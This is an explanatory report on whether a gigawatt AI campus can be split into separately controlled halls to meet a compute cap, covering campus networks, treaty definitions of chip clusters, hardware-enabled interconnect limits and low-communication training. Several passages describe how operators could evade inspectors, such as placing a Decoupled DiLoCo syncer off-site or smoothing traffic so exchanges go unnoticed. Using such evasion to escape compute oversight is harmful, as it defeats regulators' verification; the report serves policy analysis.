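# Partitioning a gigawatt AI campus into separately controlled halls under a compute cap

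## Gigawatt campuses, their halls and the networks that join them

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of neighbouring buildings, full of AI chips, that together draw about a billion watts of power. That is roughly 9 percent of New York City's peak summer demand, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts at about 11 GW. Companies build at this scale because the largest AI models need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working on one job, and the job runs well only if a fast network connects them.

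Suppose a law or treaty limits the computing power of any single AI facility. Electric power is easy to measure, so the regulator sets this facility cap at, say, 300 MW. An existing 1 GW campus draws more than three times that much. Its owner could shut down 700 MW of working machinery or try to split the campus into several smaller facilities.

The second option is to partition the campus by hall. A hall is a building, or a closed part of one, that holds AI chips and can be separated from the rest. The operator cuts the fabric between halls, which is the high-bandwidth network that lets their chips work on one job. Different organisations take control of different halls, and inspectors seal the optical links so that nobody can reconnect them unnoticed. If this works, each hall keeps its chips and power but falls below the cap and can no longer join its neighbours to train one model.

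Partitioning a campus is still a proposal. The engineering accounts that Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 describe networks that join more and more buildings into one machine, and none describes an operator dividing a campus to satisfy a rule. Judging the proposal requires understanding what those networks do and why training depends on them.

### Why training needs a fast network

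An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), and Google makes its own kind, the TPU. Companies use accelerators for training and inference. In training, a program makes a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at each step. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

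Inference is easy to divide among halls because an operator can run thousands of copies of a finished model side by side, each serving its own users without waiting for the others. One copy of a large model may spread over several machines, but *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the messages between those machines as small to medium in size. Partitioning is meant to limit training, and a divided campus would keep most of its value for inference.

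Training on very many accelerators is usually data-parallel. Several copies of the model start each step with identical parameters. Each copy processes its own share of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how much to raise or lower each parameter. The copies then add up their gradients over the network, so they all have the same total and apply the same change. The next step begins only after every copy has done this. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a normal step at Meta takes about 20 seconds on average.

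These gradients are large. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, whose gradient takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per number. A 10 Gbit/s connection, which is fast by office standards, would take 53 minutes to send it once. A thousand accelerators, each sending a share at 400 Gbit/s, would take less than a tenth of a second.

A high average speed is also not enough, because every copy waits for the last one. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of the exchange is slow, the remaining GPUs sit idle. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a single step can involve many millions of transfers, and one late transfer can hold up the whole job.

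One copy of a large model does not fit on one accelerator. Patel and Nishball (2024) write in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs up to 10.8 terabytes of memory for its parameters and the optimiser's working numbers. The NVIDIA H100 GPUs of that time had 80 gigabytes each, so storing this alone would take up to 135 of them. Engineers therefore split each copy across many accelerators. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators share the work of every layer and repeatedly exchange partial results. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator has some of the layers and passes its output to the next.

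Delay hurts tensor parallelism most, since the calculation cannot continue until the partial results arrive. The gradient exchange in data-parallel training moves a lot of data, but most of it can run while the accelerators are computing, as Si and colleagues note. So engineers keep tensor parallelism inside the rack and pipeline parallelism within a well-connected group of racks, and use data parallelism across longer distances.

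In normal operation, the traffic between halls is the traffic that tolerates distance best, so partitioning a campus by hall separates the parts of the system that depend least on fast communication. Low-communication training, in which copies of the model run many steps alone and combine their changes only occasionally, reduces that dependence further.

### From the accelerator to another campus

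The path of one gradient through a campus crosses several networks, and each gives an accelerator less bandwidth than the one before.

The first is inside the rack, where NVIDIA's standard design connects 72 accelerators through a network called NVLink. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model pretrained on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, gives NVLink's bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second for each accelerator. That figure counts both directions, so each direction carries about 7.2 Tbit/s.

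The gradient travels between racks over the backend network, also called the scale-out network, which consists of switches and mostly optical links. It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The Beam developers had 400 Gbit/s per accelerator on this network. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 800 Gbit/s, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the same figure for the company's newest sites. An accelerator therefore has between a ninth and an eighteenth as much bandwidth outside its rack as inside it.

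The reach of this second network depends on its switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues, describes a design that OpenAI and Microsoft developed with several chip makers. The design splits each 800 Gbit/s port into eight 100 Gbit/s links, each leading to a separate parallel network, or plane. Because a switch can serve many more slow links than fast ones, two tiers of switches are enough to connect 131,072 accelerators, and data pass through at most three switches.

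The planes are useless for separating the halls because every plane reaches every accelerator. Removing one plane cuts bandwidth by an eighth everywhere but leaves all the halls connected. The network also tolerates broken links. OpenAI reports several brief link failures a minute during training, with no measurable effect on the job, because the network interfaces steer around a broken path within microseconds. If an operator cut most of the links between two halls, the interfaces would route traffic over the remaining ones in the same way.

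A second network, the front end, runs alongside the backend network and carries training data, storage traffic and general traffic. In the Meta cluster described by Ardestani and colleagues, it provides a further 200 Gbit/s per accelerator. The front end does not normally carry gradients, but Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that one major firm trained across several groups of accelerators over its front-end network, and that Google did the same whenever a job outgrew a single TPU group. A partition that cut only the backend would leave this route open.

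The gradient leaves the hall and enters the campus core, a further layer of switches that joins the halls. Operators usually save money here through oversubscription, which means the machines below can send more data than the links above can carry. In the network of Si and colleagues, the ratio is 2.8 to 1 both between the zones of a building and between buildings. Compared with two GPUs in one rack, the delay is 7 times higher between racks in a zone, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings. Salpekar and colleagues, who trained on the same kind of network, therefore keep each copy of the model inside one zone or building and send only gradients between zones or buildings.

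In the procedure that Patel and Nishball describe for training across groups of accelerators, each group first adds up its gradients internally, until each accelerator holds the group's total for one slice of the model. Accelerators with the same slice in different groups then exchange those totals, and each group spreads the result internally. If each hall is a group, only about one gradient per hall crosses the campus core at each step, however many accelerators the hall contains.

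The last stage of the network connects the campus to other campuses. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes the long-distance network that has linked the company's data centers since about 2015. Microsoft has built a dedicated optical network for AI between its sites and laid over 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year. Long-distance links can now have very high capacity. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 Pbit/s for each pair of regions, where a region is a group of data center buildings. At 16 Pbit/s, or 16 million Gbit/s, a link could carry the traffic of 20,000 accelerator ports running at their full speed of 800 Gbit/s.

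Networking costs rise with distance. According to Patel and Nishball, the cheapest optical transceivers in 2024 had a reach of about 50 metres. Those for 500 metres to 2 kilometres cost up to 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances cost more than ten times as much. This is one reason campuses are compact, so the halls that a partition would separate usually stand within a short cable's reach of each other.

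### Prometheus, Fairwater and Abilene

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, comes closest to a set of islands. When complete, it will provide 1 GW across several buildings. Each group of buildings has its own fabric, and a layer that Meta calls backend aggregation joins the fabrics. Links into this layer are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1, so an accelerator with an 800 Gbit/s port would have roughly 180 Gbit/s if all its neighbours sent data out at once. In one layout that Meta shows, five buildings connect to the aggregation layer, each through its own block of edge switches, which would be an obvious place to partition the network.

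The buildings at Meta's Prometheus site are small compared with a 300 MW cap. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) lists 27 of them, a mix of weatherproof tents, rented data centers and ordinary halls spread along a business park. In early October 2026 the site had an estimated 471 MW of IT power (power for computing equipment, excluding cooling), and Epoch AI projects 1,022 MW for the third quarter of 2028. Four tents that started operating by the end of August added 103 MW, or about 26 MW each. An authority could therefore divide Prometheus in many ways.

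Meta has also shown that an owner can join separate buildings into one cluster. For an earlier cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs, the company emptied five adjacent production data centers, dug new trenches for fibre and quadrupled the network capacity, according to Converge Digest.

Microsoft, by contrast, describes a single flat network at each of its Fairwater sites, able to hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The network connects every GPU on a site to every other, at 800 Gbit/s per GPU. Microsoft put the machines on two storeys to bring the racks closer together and shorten the cables. Bandwidth is lower between sites, on the optical network that links Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta, which began operation in October 2025. Microsoft uses that network to run one training job across sites in different states.

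A flat network is harder to divide than an aggregated one. In the two-tier design of Araujo and colleagues, which Microsoft uses at Fairwater, each upper switch connects to as many as 512 lower switches, so no upper switch is tied to one part of the building. Splitting such a site would require sorting the upper switches into separate groups and re-laying the cables to match.

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, connects several buildings with one network fabric. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted four of eight planned buildings and 0.6 GW of an eventual 1.2 GW in operation, with 50,000 NVIDIA GPUs per building. Oracle (2025), which supplies the cloud infrastructure, developed its network for that campus and says it can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in multiple data centers within a two-kilometre radius. Crusoe, which built the site, also described a single integrated fabric for all eight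 buildings (RCR Wireless, *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*).

Araujo and colleagues report a pretraining run on 75,000 GPUs in one of OpenAI's clusters. A run of that size would need two Abilene buildings.

On the power figures alone, Abilene would be easy to divide under a 300 MW cap. Its eight buildings share 1.2 GW, or 150 MW each, so a pair would sit exactly at the cap. The campus next door, which Crusoe is building for Microsoft, would be harder to divide. It will have 900 MW of its own power and two buildings of up to 336 MW of IT load each, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*. Either building would exceed the cap at full load, so it would have to be divided internally.

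NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* recommends a similar layout to customers. A central spine of switches joins all the compute halls of a site into one cluster, with no fibre run longer than 500 metres. Storage, control machines and the entry points for outside fibre sit in the same central area. The halls therefore share much more than the network fabric, and anyone partitioning the site would have to relocate each of these services or decide who may keep it.

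### The reference campus

The reference campus is invented, because real campuses differ too much and change too quickly to serve as a standing example. It draws 1 GW and has four halls of 250 MW, each with 128,000 accelerators, for a total of 512,000. The assumed cap is 300 MW per facility, so each hall is below the cap by itself, but any two together exceed it.

These figures are illustrative, but they should not be absurd. The simplest test is power per accelerator, which comes to about 1.95 kW. Published figures allow a comparison:

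| Site or design | Power | Accelerators | Power per accelerator | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta cluster (Ardestani and colleagues) | 150 MW | about 83,000 | 1.8 kW | IT equipment |
| Reference campus | 1,000 MW | 512,000 | 1.95 kW | assumed total |
| Example site (NVIDIA) | 262.8 MW | 110,592 | 2.4 kW | IT and mechanical load |
| Abilene when complete (Epoch AI) | 1,200 MW | 400,000 | 3.0 kW | whole facility |

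The reference campus is near the low end of the range for power per accelerator. Meta's figure is low partly because Ardestani and colleagues chose to limit GPUs to 960 watts instead of the possible 1,200, since more chips at lower power gave more total computation. Microsoft's racks at Fairwater draw about 140 kW for up to 72 GPUs, or 1.94 kW per GPU, excluding cooling and equipment elsewhere in the building. So 128,000 accelerators in 250 MW is realistic if the 250 MW means IT power. If it has to cover the whole facility, NVIDIA's ratio would give about 105,000 accelerators per hall and Abilene's about 83,000. The example probably overstates by up to half how many accelerators a hall of this size could hold today.

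In other respects the halls resemble existing designs. One hall is about as large as NVIDIA's entire example site, which contains four compute halls. Operators often use "hall" for a much smaller room. Each building in Meta's cluster, for example, draws about 30 MW and contains four data halls. A single two-tier network of the kind Araujo and colleagues describe is just large enough for 128,000 accelerators.

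At 800 Gbit/s per accelerator, the machines in one hall can send about 102 Pbit/s in total. If the builders adopted the ratio of 4.5 to 1 that Meta gives for Prometheus, each hall would have about 23 Pbit/s of capacity to the campus core. A partition has to remove that connection, along with whatever the front-end network can carry.

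## When a divided campus counts as several facilities

Cutting the fabric between halls changes what the machines can do together, but whether it affects the owner's legal position depends on how the rule defines a facility. If a facility is everything on one site, the reference campus still exceeds the cap by the same amount after the cut. If a facility is a set of accelerators that can exchange data quickly, the cut turns one illegal facility into four legal ones.

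A legislator can choose from at least five criteria: the site, the power connection, the data links, the workload and the party in control.

The site is the easiest criterion to observe, but its boundaries can be vague. Meta's Prometheus is spread along a business park, and a company could buy the plot across the road and give it a different address. A shared power connection is also easy to check because the utility meters it, but it doesn't show whether the halls can train a model together. Two unrelated companies can draw from one substation, and one owner can give each hall its own generators while connecting them all with a single network fabric.

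A criterion based on data links is closer to the purpose of a cap, because joint training depends on those links. It needs a numerical threshold, an agreed point of measurement and a check that nobody has added a cable. A criterion based on workload is closer still, since halls that train a model together are in effect one facility, whatever connects them. But workloads can change, so four separate facilities could become one overnight, and an inspector would have to know what software ran in each hall.

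Control depends on who can give orders. A company that owns four disconnected halls can reconnect them, or run coordinated jobs in them, without anyone else's permission. Deciding who controls a hall is a separate legal problem.

### MIRI's "covered chip cluster"

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which states would register and monitor every "covered chip cluster". The definition is detailed enough to try out on a divided campus. It covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 GPU, or 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision.

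Separate chips count as one networked cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- they are physically co-located;
- the bandwidth between distinct hosts or chassis adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Any one of the conditions is enough to make the halls a single cluster, so co-located halls count as one even if the owner cuts every link between them and never runs a joint job. The draft gives no distance for co-location. One of its examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, and it does not mention a cable between them. An owner might argue that halls in separate buildings are not co-located, but that would not help with a building that is too large by itself, like those Crusoe is building for Microsoft in Abilene.

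Under another article of the draft, which addresses such arguments directly, parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" so that a covered cluster is no longer covered. The technical body that administers the agreement may also order a party to gather its chips into fewer facilities.

Scher and colleagues can use such a broad definition because covered clusters have to accept monitoring but do not have to close. Large data centers may stay in private ownership as long as inspectors have access. Dividing a campus would not help its owner avoid monitoring, because a single hall of 128,000 accelerators, each at least as fast as an H100, would have at least 8,000 times the computing power the limit allows. If a legislator copied this definition, which was written for registration, into a facility cap, the cap would ban large campuses whether or not they were divided.

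MIRI also chose the 25 Gbit/s figure for a different purpose, to keep individuals from breaking the rule by accident, since almost no internet connection outside a data center is that fast. A legislator applying such a test to halls would have to count only bandwidth across the hall boundary, because a single 800 Gbit/s accelerator port inside a hall has 32 times the allowed bandwidth. The limit would probably also have to depend on the size of the hall, since the same 25 Gbit/s now applies to 17 GPUs and to 128,000. The amount of traffic that joint training needs has to be calculated separately.

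The draft allows something like partition inside a monitored facility. The technical body may restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and their data center network, so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training. The campus would then have to divide its halls to keep operating, but it would remain one registered cluster.

In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition, which had covered only computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how an evader could exploit the earlier definition by hiding thousands of GPUs in small nodes, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and training one model across them over the internet. The condition about joint workloads already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it worked with any others.

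The amendment adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips with a lot of memory reach this limit before they reach the computing limit, so an evader can put fewer of them in each node. The limit also restricts the size of the model a node can train by itself, to roughly 210 billion parameters on Patel and Nishball's figures for training memory. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI announced it in a summary ahead of the full report.

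The amendment makes no difference to a campus hall, which far exceeds both limits, but the amendment's reasoning is still relevant. Splitting a campus into halls below the cap is much like splitting a secret cluster into nodes below the limit. The campus owner has a better case only because the halls are declared, their links are sealed and inspectors can measure what passes through the gateways.

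### Clusters defined by their links

Other proposals define a facility only by which chips can exchange data quickly, regardless of land or ownership. Under these definitions, a divided campus could count as several facilities.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the "fixed set" in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each chip to connect only to the others. Links within the pod would be fast, but links to the outside would be slow enough to make combining pods for large-scale training difficult. The chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they found any. This design makes a cluster's boundary very clear but complicates repairs, since chips in large clusters fail regularly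 and replacements would also need authorisation. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a minimal working version on real hardware.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator sets the number of chips that may connect and can raise or lower it later without rebuilding the pod. Such a cap could be worded to limit either the total number of interconnected chips or the number of others each chip may communicate with. The second version would not by itself limit the size of a cluster, because accelerators can add up gradients around a ring in which each one communicates with only two neighbours.

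Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, describe a maximum-cluster-size rule based on the fixed set. They propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in which each accelerator sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that controls its traffic. By default, the chips communicate with each other only very slowly. To form a cluster, a user sends a request to a group of chips. The chips establish a shared list of members, check that their combined speed is below the threshold, and only then open fast links to each other, while traffic to the outside stays very slow.

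That outside limit could be an average over several days, so that a user can load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end. It could also exempt encrypted backups that only the same cluster can read, and workloads that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe. Both exemptions would help a partitioned campus, which has to move finished models and stored data through its gateways without letting gradients through.

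Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies a similar idea to declared data centers during a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Operators would group their machines into pods, each with just enough machines, memory, storage and outside bandwidth to serve the largest permitted model with reasonable efficiency.

These clusters are all much smaller than a hall on the reference campus. A partition applies the same principle to 128,000 accelerators at a time, and to machines already in use. FlexHEG would take several years to develop, so an existing campus would have to rely on cut cables, seals and inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. Good hardware would not entirely remove this weakness, and the halls of a campus are particularly exposed to it because only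 about one gradient per hall has to cross at each step.

### What the cap is meant to limit

The best definition of a facility depends on why the cap exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data centers that exceed an agreed computing or networking limit from training runs that break the rules. A facility cap regulates data centers, usually to limit training runs.

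Partition limits the size of a training run only if something else limits how long the run may last, because the size of a run is speed multiplied by time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most their agreement allows for one run. At the same efficiency, a hall with 128,000 accelerators of H100 speed would need a little over two hours. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the hall would need about 91 days and the undivided campus about 23, so partition, if it works perfectly, makes a run four times slower.

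Published caps are also stricter than 300 MW per facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Two set strict limits on processing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^20. At 16-bit precision, these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 101,000 H100s. With accelerators as fast as H100s, the reference campus would need at least 51 parts to meet Miotti's limit and at least six to meet Aguirre's. Newer accelerators would raise both numbers. None of the limits compared is in megawatts, so an authority that capped power instead would have to lower its cap as chips became more efficient.

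Petrie and colleagues suggest that a regulator first decide how much training computation is dangerous, then set the maximum cluster size so low that even many clusters together could not feasibly reach that amount. The regulator would need to estimate how much slow links between clusters reduce efficiency, and leave a margin for better algorithms. That margin may not last long. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around limits on bandwidth and similar constraints, and less if AI systems did much of the research.

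A cap can also be meant to limit how much compute a party could quickly assemble after breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues use the term "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can intervene. They want chips kept in a small number of places where other states can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. A partitioned campus fits that aim, but it also keeps 512,000 accelerators close together, with power and cooling already in place. The partition would delay a breakout only by the time it takes to reconnect the halls. Halls in four distant cities would normally take longer to join, though they would be harder to watch.

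Partitioning a campus does not limit total compute. All 512,000 accelerators keep running, and their owners can use them for inference, experiments or four large training runs at once. Even without partition, a facility cap is a poor way to limit total compute, because a company can build as many facilities below the cap as it can afford. Limits on chip production would restrict the total directly, and Scher and colleagues include a power to impose them.

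### Three test cases

In the first hypothetical case, one company owns two halls in different cities, connected only by the internet. In the second, two neighbouring halls have different owners and share a substation but have no data link. In the third, the four halls of the reference campus have four owners and no direct links, but one tenant rents them all.

| Criterion | Two cities, one owner | One substation, two owners | Four owners, one tenant |
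|---|---|---|---|
| Site | two facilities | one | one |
| Power connection | two | one | one, if the halls still share it |
| Bandwidth above a line | depends on the line and how it is measured | two | four, if traffic stays below the line |
| Joint workload | one, if they train together | two | one, if the tenant trains across halls |
| Common control | one | two | one, if renting counts as control |
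| MIRI definition | one, if they exceed 25 Gbit/s or work together | one | one |

For the two cities, the result depends on whether "bandwidth" means capacity or traffic. If both halls have internet connections of 800 Gbit/s, they could in principle exchange far more than 25 Gbit/s. Thousands of unrelated data centers could do the same, so a capacity test would count them all as one facility. The regulator therefore has to measure actual traffic between the halls, including any that passes through a third location. The distance between the halls also doesn't prove that they are independent. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines distributed training as a way for Europe to combine separate sites, and recommends making it easier to connect AI infrastructure to fibre backbones.

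Treating halls as one facility because they share a substation is the clearest example of a poor definition. Neither owner can use the other's accelerators, so counting the halls together would penalize them for their choice of grid connection. A shared supply is somewhat useful for enforcement, because an authority can shut down everything behind it from one place. That is a reason to record the connection in a register, but it doesn't justify adding the halls' megawatts together.

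Dividing a campus among four owners may provide very little separation if a single tenant uses every hall. The tenant can run the same model and software in all four and coordinate the jobs through the gateways. A rule based only on ownership would count four facilities, even though one organisation can use the full 1 GW. Arrangements involving several companies are already common. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI each have a role.

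A cap meant to permit partition therefore needs to count halls separately only while traffic between them stays below a stated limit, no training job spans them, and no owner, operator or tenant controls more capacity than the cap allows. The inspection rules can still define a facility more broadly. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring must cover every combination of chips above the threshold, and four legal halls on one campus are such a combination.

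## How little traffic must pass between halls to prevent joint training

If a compute cap counts halls separately only while traffic between them stays below a limit, that limit must be far below the fabric's capacity to prevent joint training. Ordinary data-parallel training across all four halls of the reference campus would need only about 0.02 percent of each hall's 23 Pbit/s of capacity to the campus core, and low-communication training would need about one part in two million.

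### Traffic per hall

The share is so small because only one combined gradient per hall has to leave. The four halls can add up their gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which each hall sends data only to the next one. Each hall cuts its gradient into quarters and, in each of the first three rounds, passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own matching quarter. Each hall then holds one finished quarter of the total, and three more rounds carry the finished quarters around the ring. Each hall sends six quarters in total, or one and a half times the size of its gradient.

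With M halls, each hall sends 2(M − 1)/M gradients. The average traffic that a hall sends, and also receives, is therefore:

> traffic per hall = 2(M − 1)/M × parameters × bytes per value ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ring factor in an example with three clusters and a 100-billion-parameter model. At four bytes per value, one exchange moves 533 GB. A 1 Gbit/s link would take 1.18 hours to carry it, while 500 training steps of one second each take a little over eight minutes. The accelerators would be idle most of the time, so Qi and colleagues concluded that they had to compress the data more than tenfold.

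Suppose the four halls of the reference campus train a model with 2 trillion parameters, and each step takes 10 seconds. At 16 bits per value, the gradient takes up 4 TB and each hall sends 6 TB per exchange. An exchange at every step requires 600 GB/s, or 4.8 Tbit/s, which is the full speed of only six of the hall's 128,000 accelerator ports. An operator could remove 99.9 percent of the links to the campus core and still have almost five times the capacity needed.

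The halls can also exchange less often and use fewer bits per value, which reduces the traffic further:

| Interval between exchanges | 16 bits per value | 4 bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 4.8 Tbit/s | 1.2 Tbit/s |
| 24 steps | 200 Gbit/s | 50 Gbit/s |
| 100 steps | 48 Gbit/s | 12 Gbit/s |
| 500 steps | 9.6 Gbit/s | 2.4 Gbit/s |

One 400 Gbit/s optical link has 33 times the capacity needed to carry 12 Gbit/s. Even if every accelerator stopped during the exchange, the pause would last 30 seconds for every 1,000 seconds of training, so the campus would lose about 3 percent of its time.

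Dividing the campus into more halls raises the traffic per hall only modestly, since the ring factor is 1 for two halls, 1.5 for four and 1.75 for eight. The number of accelerators in a hall doesn't affect the traffic if the model and the time per step stay the same.

Every row of the table except the first assumes that a model still learns well when its copies exchange updates so rarely. Most of the evidence for that comes from DiLoCo and its successors.

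### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

A team at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training on data that has to stay on many consumer devices.

In DiLoCo, several learners train in parallel. A learner is a group of accelerators that holds a full copy of the model, and on a partitioned campus each hall would be one. All learners start with the same parameters. Each trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, using a standard algorithm such as AdamW, then calculates how far each parameter has moved. The learners average these changes over the network, use the average as a gradient to update their common starting point, and continue training from the updated parameters.

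This last update uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. The DiLoCo team found that it produced a much better model than simply averaging the parameters.

If the learners synchronize every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of 100 but still arrives in large bursts. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the parameters into fragments and sending different fragments at different steps. The learners keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the averaged version a few steps later. Average traffic stays the same, but the peak falls towards the average, so an inspector who looked only for periodic bursts could miss the exchange.

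Both methods still make the learners keep pace with each other, so one slow hall delays the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. Their design, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, adds a central program called the syncer, which keeps the current version of the model and works as follows:

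1. Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress to the syncer after every step.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, it waits slightly longer so that more can take part.
3. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and combines their changes. Learners that have processed more data since the last exchange count for more.
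4. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their old version without stopping.

In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the syncer updated each one every 24 steps, so each learner sent one fragment per step.

The developers mainly wanted to make training more reliable. They simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. A conventional job that could drop failed machines spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for eight decoupled learners. So AI companies have good reason to improve these methods even if no government imposes a facility cap.

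The design would also make a partition harder to enforce. Learners normally communicate only with the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, so a company could put it on a rented cloud server far from the campus. An inspector who measured only traffic between halls would then find none. Breaking one hall's connection for an hour wouldn't stop the run, because the other halls would continue and the disconnected one could catch up later by copying the model from another learner.

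Giving the halls different chips would do little to prevent joint training. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest before the team added further random variation in speed. The model performed about as well as one trained with every learner waiting for the slowest.

### How well low-communication training works

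The main comparison in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper is between eight decoupled learners and ordinary data-parallel training. The models are versions of Google's Gemma with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over seven text and seven vision benchmarks:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, decoupled | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
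| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are practically equal, while the decoupled models score slightly lower on vision in every row. The difference does not seem permanent. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the decoupled version scored higher on both averages.

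Douillard and colleagues conclude that their method improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow. Three model sizes and differences of a point or two are weak evidence for a trend, but the results don't show the method breaking down at larger sizes. The number of learners matters little at the scale of a campus. The 2-billion-parameter model did as well with four learners, the number on the reference campus, as with two, and its vision scores dropped noticeably only with 16.

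The team also simulated how much bandwidth the 5-billion-parameter model would need to keep the accelerators computing 90 percent of the time. The figures are in Gbit/s:

| Step time and number of sites | Data-parallel | Decoupled, 16 bits | Decoupled, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second, 2 sites | 104 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 5 seconds, 2 sites | 21 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 1 second, 8 sites | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
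| 5 seconds, 8 sites | 37 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

Decoupled training in 4 bits needs roughly 250 times less bandwidth than data-parallel training in each case. The formula above gives 80, 3.3 and 0.83 Gbit/s for the first row, which is within a factor of two of the values there. That is accurate enough to set a limit, because the methods differ by factors of hundreds.

Douillard and colleagues also trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, while data-parallel training over the same long-distance connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call the comparison somewhat contrived, because they had not tried to reserve bandwidth, as a company would before a large run. The similar speed of the first two runs matters most for a partition. A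 thousand kilometres of ordinary network hardly slowed training, so a few hundred metres between sealed halls would not slow it at all.

#### How far the data can shrink

Compression can reduce the traffic only so far. Douillard and colleagues tested lower precision for the changes that learners exchange, using the 2-billion-parameter model. Going from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.09 percent. The loss rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and by 83 percent at 1 bit, which ruined the model.

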